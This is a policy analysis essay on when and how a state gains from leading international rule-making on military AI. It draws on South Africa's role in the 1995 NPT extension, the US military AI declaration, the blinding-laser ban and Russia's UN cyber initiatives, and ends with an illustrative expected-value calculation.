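Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, in a brief for CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, sort costly signals about AI by when the state bears the cost. A government ties its hands with a public commitment, such as a policy statement or a vote at the UN, and bears a cost only if it breaks the commitment. Sunk costs come at the start, such as spending on sites for testing AI. Instalment costs continue over time, as those of long-term verification would. Reducible costs also come at the start, but the state can partly earn them back, as with investment in AI models that are easier to interpret.

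A state that leads on military AI can show that it is serious in several ways. One listed in the table is publishing weapons reviews, the legal checks many states make before adopting a new weapon.

| What the state does | What it costs | How an insincere state could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Bind its own forces by law | Its army loses options that an enemy may keep | Write broad exceptions, or repeal the law later |
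| Publish its weapons reviews | Enemies and critics learn about its weapons' faults | Publish only the flattering ones |
| Open its systems to inspection | Inspectors may learn military secrets | Update the software after they leave |
| Pay for other countries' training and expertise | Money, every year | Pay, and change nothing in its own army |

Inspections would be the most convincing of these acts and probably the hardest to accept, for the reasons Coe and Vaynman give. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner also warn that the openness a signal requires can conflict with security. A law binding the state's own forces is more realistic for a middle power. The state gives up little if its army never planned to use autonomous weapons, so the law would then be a weak signal. It would be a stronger one from a country with a hostile neighbour, such as South Korea.

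Paying for other countries' training shows that a state cares about the subject, but not that it would restrain itself. It may be more useful for making friends. Publishing legal reviews of weapons seems the most neglected option. A government could leave out the technical details and still show what questions its lawyers asked and whether they ever rejected a weapon.

Companies can complicate a state's efforts to be credible, because their interests may differ from their government's. According to CSET, commitments are more credible when public and private leaders send compatible messages. A government that promises to keep weapons under human control will be less convincing if its largest arms company advertises weapons that don't need it.

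### South Africa in 1995

South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons before it took a leading role. Under apartheid, it had secretly built six nuclear devices. In February 1990, President F. W. de Klerk ordered them dismantled, and the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. De Klerk revealed the programme only in March 1993, and international inspectors finished verifying the country's nuclear facilities that July, according to *Birth of a norm champion* (Onderco and Van Wyk, 2019).

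In 1995 the treaty's members had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The United States, its allies and Russia wanted an indefinite extension. Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, feared that this would free the nuclear powers from any pressure to disarm. South Africa, now led by Nelson Mandela, supported indefinite extension but proposed pairing it with a set of disarmament principles and a stronger process for reviewing the treaty. The conference adopted all three without a vote.

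The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala, later called South Africa's proposal the second most important factor in the outcome, after the members' shared wish to extend the treaty in some form. *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* (du Preez, 2026) quotes him. Jean du Preez helped draft the principles, but Dhanapala, a Sri Lankan diplomat, had no obvious reason to flatter South Africa.

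#### Would the treaty have survived anyway?

Onderco and Van Wyk think the indefinite extension would probably have happened even if South Africa had opposed it. It needed about 90 votes, and two weeks before the conference German diplomats counted 101 countries as firmly committed and 12 more as leaning that way. Canada was also collecting signatures in support.

Du Preez is less sure. Canada claimed 103 signatures but kept its list private, and some delegates who signed told the South Africans that they had no instructions from their capitals. Two campaign groups that reviewed the public statements found only 63 to 73 delegations in favour of unconditional, indefinite extension, and about 92 that were undecided or preferred something else. Promises of votes in UN elections are also often broken, so Canada's list may have overstated support for extension.

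They disagree less about what South Africa added. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, as many as a third of the treaty's members would not have agreed to indefinite extension without the accompanying decisions. A narrow majority could have extended the treaty over their objections, but doing so would have left the members badly divided. South Africa's contribution was therefore to make the extension acceptable to nearly every member, which matters because countries are free to leave the treaty.

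#### Disarmament or the new government?

Onderco and Van Wyk accept that giving up its nuclear weapons brought South Africa moral authority, and the country used that authority. In *Statement by the Foreign Minister of The Republic of South Africa*, Alfred Nzo (1995) told the conference that his country had destroyed its weapons and joined the treaty because it saw its security in the treaty's provisions, an argument few other delegations could have made from experience.

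But most of the credit went to a different government from the one that disarmed. De Klerk's government gave up the weapons after the war in Angola had ended and the Soviet threat had faded, when the weapons had lost much of their purpose. Officials also felt pressure to join the treaty before the African National Congress (ANC), Mandela's party, took power. Disarming was still a real sacrifice, but a smaller one than it would have been ten years earlier.

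South Africa's new government had allies that disarmament alone could not have won. It had joined the Non-Aligned Movement in 1994, and many of the movement's members had supported the ANC in exile. An apartheid government with the same record on nuclear weapons would not have had these allies. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had also agreed to give up the nuclear weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union, but none of them played a comparable part.

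The new government also made the decisive choice, only about two weeks before the conference. South African diplomats had spent months preparing a different plan, which would have continued the treaty in periods of perhaps fifteen years and required the members to vote for each new one. On 1 April 1995, Deputy President Thabo Mbeki overruled them. He argued that freedom from the threat of nuclear weapons was close to a human right and that the treaty was too important to put at risk. Two diplomats, Peter Goosen and du Preez, then had to produce the principles overnight.

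American pressure may have played a part. President Clinton had raised the subject with Mbeki in Washington a few weeks earlier and called the treaty's permanent renewal his top foreign policy priority. Du Preez says colleagues in both governments knew of no evidence that the pressure worked. Onderco and Van Wyk, who could not interview Mbeki, suspect he was thinking of both relations with Washington and human rights. Either way, the principles were South Africa's own idea, although Canadian diplomats had discussed similar points with Goosen beforehand.

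South Africa's diplomats were not especially candid. While still planning a renewable treaty, they told the Americans they favoured extending it "perpetually", without explaining that they did not mean "indefinitely". The Americans and Canadians apparently took them for allies. Both sides could deal with South Africa partly because neither knew exactly what it wanted. This was useful for a broker, but it would have been embarrassing if the original plan had become public.

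This suggests that disarmament greatly helped South Africa but was not enough to make it a broker. Disarmament made the new government's argument believable, but the government still had to decide what to argue and needed contacts to get a hearing.

#### What South Africa gained

When Vice President Al Gore visited the conference, he met only the South African and Egyptian delegations, and he told American diplomats to work closely with the South Africans. *The New York Times* described South Africa as a new leader of the developing world. Abdul Minty's *The South African concept on nukes* (1995) presented the country's contribution as a success that June. Du Preez says Minty had argued against indefinite extension at the April meeting, but Minty maintains that he supported it.

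In 1998 South Africa formed the New Agenda Coalition with Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, Slovenia and Sweden. Two years later the coalition got the nuclear powers to accept 13 practical steps towards disarmament, including an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. This is unusually good evidence of lasting influence, because the states that mattered most made concessions on paper. But du Preez also credits the American delegation's willingness to negotiate, broad support from developing countries and a skilful Norwegian moderator.

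South Africa's position also opened a deep divide with important members of the Non-Aligned Movement, and its own mission to the UN pressed the delegation to change course. The nuclear powers have since neglected most of what they promised in 1995 and 2000, and because the treaty is now permanent, other members can no longer withhold renewal. South Africa gained standing from the bargain, but the bargain did less for disarmament than it had hoped.

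### The American declaration on military AI

In 2023 the United States had a reasonable claim to lead on responsible military AI because it had already made rules for its own armed forces. They had followed a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, and in 2020 they became the first in the world to adopt ethical principles for AI, according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*.

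On the last day of the summit in The Hague that February, the United States presented its own political declaration. It had twelve guidelines, later reduced to ten measures. The final text, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, says that forces should use AI "within a responsible human chain of command and control". It was more specific than the Dutch summit's text.

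The launch probably caught the Dutch hosts off guard. Javadi and Onderco, writing for the European Leadership Network, a think tank, interpret it as a message that military AI needed American leadership. The summit's text did not mention the declaration, apparently to keep China's support. A great power can thus bring attention to a middle power's project and still create difficulties for the host.

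*U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) reported that 47 states had endorsed the American text by November 2023. The number had reached 54 by March 2024, when the State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries. The participants planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Austria had not endorsed the Dutch summit's text, so its willingness to help run the American process was a success for Washington.

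After the change of administration in 2025, the United States voted against the UN resolution on military AI that it had supported a year earlier, and it did not attend the Geneva meeting in 2026. The declaration's process also stopped, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. The text still exists, but the working groups that might have put it into practice seem to have ended.

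#### The American reasons

The United States' *Explanation of vote* says that the administration will reject all UN efforts "to assert control over AI". It warns against centralised control of both AI and American forces, and says that settling the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and hold back innovation. It also says that the United States remains the "gold standard" for military AI and welcomes discussions with other countries, but outside the UN.

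The resolution created only a three-day informal meeting, so the American objection must be to where the process might lead. That worry is understandable, given the ambitions the Dutch government had expressed at home. A government that opposes the likely outcome can sensibly object to the first step. It can also oppose a UN process and still hold its own forces to high standards.

The United States' preference for talks outside the UN is harder to reconcile with its later actions. The REAIM summits and its own declaration were both outside the UN, yet it declined to endorse the summit text at A Coruña and let the declaration's process lapse. Just Security reports that its January 2026 military AI strategy mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle, calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism", and restricts AI only to "any lawful use". The law still rules out a good deal,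 but the declaration also called for safeguards beyond legal compliance, such as oversight of the most dangerous uses by senior officials.

The simplest explanation is that the United States elected a government with different aims. Patell and Guest call this "type shift". A signal can show what the people in charge want, but they may change their minds or lose an election. A new administration could easily drop the declaration, because no law required the working groups to meet and few American voters would have noticed that they had stopped.

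A government can also seem to have changed its position when it hasn't, as Britain did after it refused to sign the Paris statement on AI. But the United States clearly had changed its position, since it used its explanation of vote to reject a process that the previous administration had supported.

### Double standards

Critics of a leading state often point out that it makes or sells the thing it wants to limit. Minty described the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1994 as discriminatory, because the nuclear powers were under very little pressure to give up their own weapons. More recently, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner write that the United States sends a strong message about its values by promoting AI that respects democracy and privacy, but exposes itself to charges of hypocrisy.

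Some of these charges are themselves hypocritical. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* quotes a Beijing Daily reporter who, after the A Coruña summit, criticised the United States for refusing to sign binding rules on military AI. The declaration was not binding, and China had not signed it either.

A state that owns the weapon has an advantage because it has something to give up. The United States, Russia and Israel are all big arms producers, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). If one of them backed binding rules and stopped making autonomous weapons, it would probably affect the talks more than another resolution from a country that makes none. France and Britain mattered to the landmine ban for the same reason.

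The advantage of leading depends on the state giving something up. South Africa had done so before it asked anything of the nuclear powers, whereas the American plan of 1946 required other states to make their sacrifices first. If a state keeps building a weapon while campaigning to limit it, others will listen because they want to know its terms, but they may not believe what it says.

Whether a leading state is accused of double standards also depends on what its proposed rule demands. South Korea exports a lot of arms and has still won huge majorities for its work on military AI. It asks other states to use the technology responsibly and lawfully, which it can say it does itself. These modest demands have also lost it some support from those who want more. Austria, Brazil and South Africa did not endorse the first summit's text, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the text's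 commitments weak. A leading state can usually avoid charges of hypocrisy by proposing only what it already does, but such a proposal changes very little.

### How far does the damage spread?

A state that breaks its word may lose credibility on everything, or only on the subject concerned. George Downs and Michael Jones argued for the narrower view in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (2002), on the grounds that a state has several reputations at once. In their account, when a state breaks an agreement, others trust it less mainly on agreements that would burden it in similar ways, or that it values no more than the one it broke. A government that abandons an environmental treaty because of its coal industry might therefore remain a trusted military ally.

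There is better evidence that breaking promises damages a state's credibility in the same policy area than in other areas. Douglas Gibler found in *The Costs of Reneging* (2008) that a record of breaking alliance promises made new alliances less likely. The study looked at the effect on later alliances, so it does not show whether the same state would also find it harder to get a trade deal.

There is less research on promises of restraint. Patell and Guest cite Cebul and colleagues (2021), who found that a reputation for restraint makes a state's reassurances more believable, and Takei (2025), who concluded from a survey experiment that the prospect of public disapproval can make such promises credible. Patell and Guest doubt that public disapproval would be enough when the stakes are very high, since voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign rival.

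A state's credibility also depends on whether people blame the leader or the country. In two survey experiments published in 2018, Jonathan Renshon, Allan Dafoe and Paul Huth found that reputations attach to both. The effect was large for countries and moderate for leaders, and leaders mattered more when they had more influence over the decision. The experiments were about a state's resolve in a conflict, so they are only a rough guide to promises about AI. If the findings apply, a new American president could repair some of the damage from 2025 but would inherit the rest.

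The United States may have suffered only limited damage from changing its vote on military AI. In September 2026 every G20 country endorsed the Carolina Principles, and Britain announced an AI defence partnership with the Pentagon. No other G20 country seems to have treated the changed vote as a reason to avoid new agreements with Washington. But the United States is so powerful that others may deal with it whether or not they trust it, and a middle power that reversed itself could not count on the same treatment.

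Distrust over other issues can also spread to AI. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that some of the hesitation at A Coruña came from tensions between the United States and its European allies. Those tensions had little to do with military AI. This evidence is anecdotal, and hesitation is not quite the same as disbelief, but it fits the narrower theory badly.

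The best test would come if a later American administration revived the 2023 declaration. The governments that agreed to chair its working groups would then have to decide whether to commit their diplomats' time again. They would have good reason to ask first for something the next president could not drop so easily, such as a law or several years of funding.

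## When is it worth the cost to lead early?

A government that commits its diplomats to new rules on AI can start while few armies use the technology or wait until the danger is obvious. Sweden and the Red Cross sought rules early on lasers that blind soldiers, as Russia did on the security of computer networks. Both efforts produced agreements years later, but neither produced the text its sponsors had first proposed.

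### Why move first, and why wait

The first state to raise a subject usually chooses the forum, and the talks can be hard to move afterwards. That state also offers the first definition and the first draft, which other states then have to argue against. If the subject is a weapon that nobody has bought yet, no company has a contract to lose and no army has built its plans around it.

An early leader has to write rules for a technology nobody fully understands. Rivals can copy the idea, or join the talks and rewrite the draft. The ministers who backed the project may leave office before it produces results, and other governments may lose interest.

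*Has Russia Overplayed Its Hand in UN Cyber Negotiations?* (Pavlova, Painter and Ashton-Hart, 2026) reports that most UN members opposed Russia's proposed treaty on information security, partly because technology moves faster than treaty talks and because norms needed time to develop before states could agree on binding rules. It is reasonable to argue that a treaty comes too early, but the argument also suits governments that never want binding rules. The same article reports that the major powers with offensive cyber capabilities have little interest in limiting themselves. When a leading state is told that its proposal is too early, it should ask what would have to change first.

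Governments that do not have a weapon have no vested interest in defending it, but they may also see no reason to worry about it.

### Blinding lasers

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare that using laser weapons against people was illegal. Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, recalls that a few states interested in such weapons opposed the idea, while most others thought the weapons were science fiction. Sweden raised the subject at the UN in 1986 and 1987 and met the same indifference. So the states whose agreement mattered most already had vested interests in 1986.

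The Red Cross, where Doswald-Beck worked as a lawyer, then spent several years gathering evidence. Between 1989 and 1991 it held four meetings of experts on how the lasers worked, what they did to the eye and how blindness affected soldiers. Some governments had argued that it was better to be blinded than killed, so the Red Cross also compared blindness with other war injuries. It published the findings in 1993.

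Sweden also needed a forum. The parties to the CCW were preparing to review their rules on landmines, and most did not want to take up a second subject. Sweden pressed them until they left room for a new protocol. By January 1995, 25 countries supported one, and only the United States spoke against having one at all. Because the parties decided by consensus, that objection alone could block the protocol.

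In spring 1995 a Chinese company offered a portable laser for sale at an arms fair, with a leaflet that listed injuring an enemy's eyes among its main uses. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck says this news looked discouraging but helped, because governments could no longer treat the problem as remote. Human Rights Watch published a report on the American programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary in July. On 1 September, three weeks before the conference, the Pentagon announced it would support a ban. Arkin (1995), in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, called this a stunning reversal of a 22-year-old policy.

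On 13 October 1995, the parties adopted the protocol banning blinding lasers. The conference had been called to deal with landmines, but those talks broke down. The protocol was the first ban since 1868 on a weapon not yet used in battle, although Britain had put a dazzling laser on some of its warships in the early 1980s and later removed it.

#### Whose text was it?

Sweden's draft would have banned any use of lasers against people that was meant or expected to seriously damage their eyesight. The final text bans only weapons specifically designed to blind permanently, wording that came largely from the Pentagon's new policy. States may not use or transfer such weapons, but they may produce them. With other lasers, they only have to take feasible precautions. Sweden still had some influence at the end. Late on 3 October, it asked a few delegations to keep working on a weak paragraph about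 precautions, and the protocol uses their version.

A ban in 1986, when Sweden first tried for one, would have had less evidence behind it than the protocol agreed nine years later, and even then negotiators lacked some of the knowledge they needed. Several delegations wanted a number to define blindness, so the protocol uses a score on an eye chart. Specialists told them that the score measures blurred vision, the kind cataracts cause, whereas a laser destroys parts of the retina. The delegations kept the number because no better international standard existed, and added a description in words.

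The laser ban therefore supports starting early, but it gives little reason to expect a quick agreement. Without the years of preparation, the ban's supporters would probably not have had a draft, medical evidence and a place on the agenda when the United States changed its position. But the agreement also took laser weapons that were about to go into production, and pressure on the Pentagon from campaigners and Congress.

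Sweden won its Security Council seat a year later, but nothing in the accounts of the ban connects the two.

Blinding lasers are a limited comparison for AI. Negotiators could separate them from the lasers armies valued, such as range-finders, but it is harder to separate software that selects targets from software that helps a soldier find them. Armies have also begun to use autonomous weapons in Ukraine, so a state that takes up rules for them now is no longer early. A state may still be early on rules for AI in nuclear command.

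### Russia and information security

Russia introduced a resolution on information security in the General Assembly's First Committee in 1998, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Russia wanted to limit how the United States could use its large lead in computing. The next year, Russia proposed a set of principles that received little support, Carnegie Endowment (2021) reports. A small group of government experts met in 2004 and 2005 but could not agree on a report.

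In *The Evolution of the UN Group of Governmental Experts on Cyber Issues*, Tiirmaa-Klaar (2021) explains that few senior officials anywhere thought much about cyberattacks before 2007. That year, a wave of attacks disrupted Estonia's banks, media and government websites for three weeks. Tiirmaa-Klaar, who was Estonia's cyber ambassador when she wrote this, describes the attacks as part of a Russian campaign. She finds it ironic that attacks on other countries' networks helped increase support for Russia's yearly resolutions.

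Russia wanted a binding treaty, but it lost control of the content as more governments became interested. Pavlova and colleagues say the United States joined Russia in proposing voluntary norms to derail the treaty. In 2013 the experts agreed that existing international law applies in cyberspace, which was the Western position, and in 2015 they agreed on eleven voluntary norms.

After another group failed in 2017, Russia won approval for a working group open to every UN member. Western governments feared Russia would use it to start again, but most newcomers said they would build on what the experts had already agreed. Tiirmaa-Klaar writes that they were happy to have a seat at last but did not want to look like Russia's puppets. The talks have since become a permanent UN process, which held its first organisational session in March 2026.

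#### The cybercrime convention

Russia had more success with a UN treaty on cybercrime. Members of the Council of Europe and several other countries had already negotiated a cybercrime treaty, the Budapest Convention of 2001. Russia took part in those talks but rejected the result, and from 2010 it campaigned openly for a UN treaty. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted to start negotiations. OCCRP's *Russia Slips from Center Stage as UN Cybercrime Treaty Negotiations Forge Ahead* points out that fewer than half of all member states voted in favour. The resolution still passed because abstentions do not count against it.

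The convention that the Assembly adopted in December 2024 differs greatly from Russia's draft. Russia wanted to criminalise vaguely defined extremism and incitement to subversion, but the other negotiators rejected this, and the final text covers a much narrower set of crimes. Just Security attributes the outcome largely to a coalition of democracies. According to Lawfare, the Council of Europe found that the convention's core concepts came from the Budapest Convention and two older UN treaties. More countries also joined the Budapest Convention after the UN talks began, which is nearly the opposite of what Russia wanted.

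Most of these accounts come from opponents of Russia's plans. Christopher Painter was the first American cyber diplomat, and the Council of Europe has an interest in defending its own convention. But the differences between the Russian draft and the final text are on record, and they support the main point that Russia chose the subject and the forum while other states wrote most of the content.

The Russian government still claims the convention as its own. In January 2026 the state news agency RIA Novosti described it as the work of Russia's Prosecutor General's Office. But the treaty is known as the Hanoi Convention, after the city where governments signed it in October 2025. VietnamPlus' *Hanoi Convention puts Vietnam at forefront of cybercrime fight* (2026) presents Vietnam as a leader on cybercrime. Vietnam's state media are poor evidence of what other governments think, but Vietnam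 evidently considers its role as host worth publicizing, even though it joined late.

According to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026), 96 countries had signed the convention by early December 2026, but only three of the 40 needed for it to take effect had ratified it. Russia had begun to ratify in January but was not among the three. The United States had not signed, which matters because American companies hold much of the evidence that investigators in other countries need.

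Russia could still gain more. Governments will meet in January 2027 to consider negotiating a protocol, and Russia and Egypt have already proposed adding more crimes. An early leader that stays in the process can try again when others are tired or absent. This takes unusual patience, and few democracies could count on keeping the same policy for 28 years.

Estonia, which did not launch the talks, is a rough example of a late starter. After 2007, it knew more than most countries about living through a large cyberattack. Riveros Moreno de Tagle (2025), in *Bridging the Geopolitical Divide in Cyber Governance*, says that Estonian diplomacy was crucial in reviving the expert groups and reaching the 2015 agreement. That may give Estonia too much credit, since Painter attributes the agreement mainly to the United States and Russia both seeing value in it. Still, other countries seem to have come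 to listen to Estonia on this subject even though it wasn't first.

### What leading costs

#### Staff and money

Leading early mainly takes skilled people's time. Tiirmaa-Klaar writes that the continuity of the UN cyber talks depended essentially on two diplomats, Michele Markoff of the United States and Andrey Krutskikh of Russia. In 2021 an Australian expert, Johanna Weaver, spent three months in New York during the pandemic to help settle the last disputes. A large foreign ministry can spare people like these more easily than a small one.

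The cybercrime negotiations particularly strained small countries, which had to cover the cybersecurity talks at the same time. Pavlova and colleagues report that governments took specialists away from their normal work, often the officials who handled international cooperation on cybercrime. They think the talks ended more because of tiredness than real agreement. All the participants faced these demands, and a leader would also have had to prepare drafts and lobby.

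Riveros Moreno de Tagle, a Mexican diplomat, warns that a shortage of specialists, money or consistent policy can weaken a middle power's credibility. She recommends a permanent cyber unit in the foreign ministry. A similar unit for AI would have to hire people whom technology companies also want, and keep them through years when little happens.

None of these accounts gives the total cost of leading, and UN budgets would not show it because governments pay their own diplomats.

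#### Limits on one's own forces

A state that leads on a rule normally has to follow it. During the laser talks, Britain said that one draft would force it to restrict its ordinary use of lasers and make its other weapons less accurate, and negotiators changed the draft. The United States gave up more, because its army had to cancel its rifle-mounted laser just before production.

Sweden does not seem to have given up any weapon. Human Rights Watch named seven countries that had developed or reportedly researched blinding lasers, and Sweden was not one of them. Leading therefore required little sacrifice from the Swedish army, so it was weak evidence of Sweden's willingness to restrain itself.

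An early rule is also risky because nobody yet knows how useful the weapon will be. Finland and Poland joined the landmine ban and later decided they needed the mines. A country that bans autonomous weapons for its own forces now could likewise decide it needs them after a war has shown what they can do, and leaving the ban would be more embarrassing if it had led the campaign.

#### Friction with allies

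The best-documented pressure on allies concerns the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which its sponsors took through the UN General Assembly. On 17 October 2016, ten days before a vote on a resolution to start negotiations, the US mission to NATO circulated a paper urging the alliance's members and partners to vote against it and "not to merely abstain", according to Reif (2016), in *UN Approves Start of Nuclear Ban Talks*. The mission also asked them to stay out of any negotiations that followed, according to the campaign group ICAN (2016).

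The resolution passed by 123 votes to 38, with 16 abstentions. Every NATO member voted against it except the Netherlands, which abstained after its parliament had pressed the government to support it. Many of these governments would have voted no anyway, because they rely on American nuclear weapons for protection. The paper shows that the United States worried about losing some of their votes, but not how many votes it changed.

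Sweden, then outside NATO, came under more direct pressure. It voted to adopt the treaty in July 2017, and its foreign minister intended to sign. US defence secretary Jim Mattis then wrote to his Swedish counterpart. According to Swedish reporting summarised by Defense News (2017), he warned that signing could harm cooperation between the two countries' defence industries and would prevent Sweden from joining NATO later. Jim Townsend, a former Pentagon official, doubted that the United States would punish a close friend in a dangerous region.

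Sweden never signed, and it joined NATO in 2024. The letter may have contributed to the decision not to sign, but the defence minister was reportedly already against it, and Sweden had its own reasons to keep the option of NATO membership open.

Other countries were harder to persuade. In October 2020 the United States urged governments that had joined the treaty to withdraw, according to Common Dreams (2020). Forty-seven countries had ratified it by then, and the fiftieth did so within days of the news. Chatham House (2021) notes that several NATO partner countries joined despite the alliance's united opposition. Austria and Ireland were among them.

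The pressure probably works best on governments that want something the ally can withhold. Canada and Norway led the landmine and cluster munitions bans from inside NATO, although the United States stayed out of both. But nuclear deterrence is central to the alliance in a way landmines never were. A US ally considering leading on AI therefore needs to know whether Washington sees the proposal as a nuisance or as a threat to US military plans, and that view may change with the next election.

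### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that leading costs a state 4 units whether it starts early or late. An early attempt has a 15 percent chance of success, and success brings 20 units because the state can shape the rule before others have fixed their positions. A late attempt has a 30 percent chance because more governments see the danger by then, but success brings only 10 units.

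Suppose also that a failed attempt still brings 2, in contacts, expertise and a draft the state can use again. The early attempt is then worth

0.15 × 20 + 0.85 × 2 − 4 = 0.7

and the late one is worth

0.30 × 10 + 0.70 × 2 − 4 = 0.4

Leading early is slightly better. But failure may instead do harm, for example by annoying an ally or making the government look naive. If a failed attempt brings no benefit and subtracts a further 2, the results change.

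| | Lead early | Lead late |
|---|---|---|
| A failed attempt brings 2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| A failed attempt costs a further 2 | −2.7 | −2.4 |

Now the late attempt is better than the early one, but both lose, and the state should leave the work to someone else.

Whether the early or the late attempt is better depends on the value of a failed attempt, because success adds 3 units to the expected value of each (0.15 × 20 for the early attempt and 0.30 × 10 for the late one). The early attempt fails more often, so the benefit or harm from failure affects its expected value more. A failure has to bring at least about 1.2 units for the early attempt to be worth making, and at least about 1.4 for the late one.

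Small changes in the other numbers can matter as much. Sweden worked on lasers for nine years, so an early start may well cost more than a late one. If the early attempt costs 5 rather than 4, its value falls from 0.7 to −0.3. If instead its chance of success is 20 percent rather than 15, its value rises to 1.6. Nobody can estimate such chances to within five percentage points, so the example is more useful for identifying a government's assumptions than for deciding what it should do.

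### Which numbers past cases can supply

A foreign ministry can use its salary, travel and conference budgets to make a fairly good estimate of what leading would cost. The harm to the country's armed forces is harder to predict for a new technology, but military planners can at least say which projects the rule would stop. Past disputes give some idea of how an ally might react, though they are more useful for predicting whether it will complain than whether it will carry out a threat.

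In some past cases, a failed proposal also helped later efforts. Sweden's defeats in 1986 and 1987 drew the Red Cross into the subject, and Ireland's withdrawn proposal of 1958 led to a unanimous resolution three years later. But both efforts eventually succeeded, and a proposal that failed for good may have left its sponsor with nothing.

Any estimate of the chance of success is closer to a guess. The laser and cyber talks both advanced after governments had seen a real product or attack, which suggests that late attempts do better, though two cases are too few to show how much better.

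The value of success to the leader is the least certain number in the example. An early success is assumed to be worth 20, twice as much as a late one, because the leader shapes the rule. Sweden started early on lasers and Russia on cyber, but the Pentagon supplied the key wording on lasers and Western governments shaped much of the content on cyber. If that is typical, 20 is too high. At 15, with everything else unchanged, the early attempt is worth about −0.1, and waiting is better even when failure leaves something useful behind.
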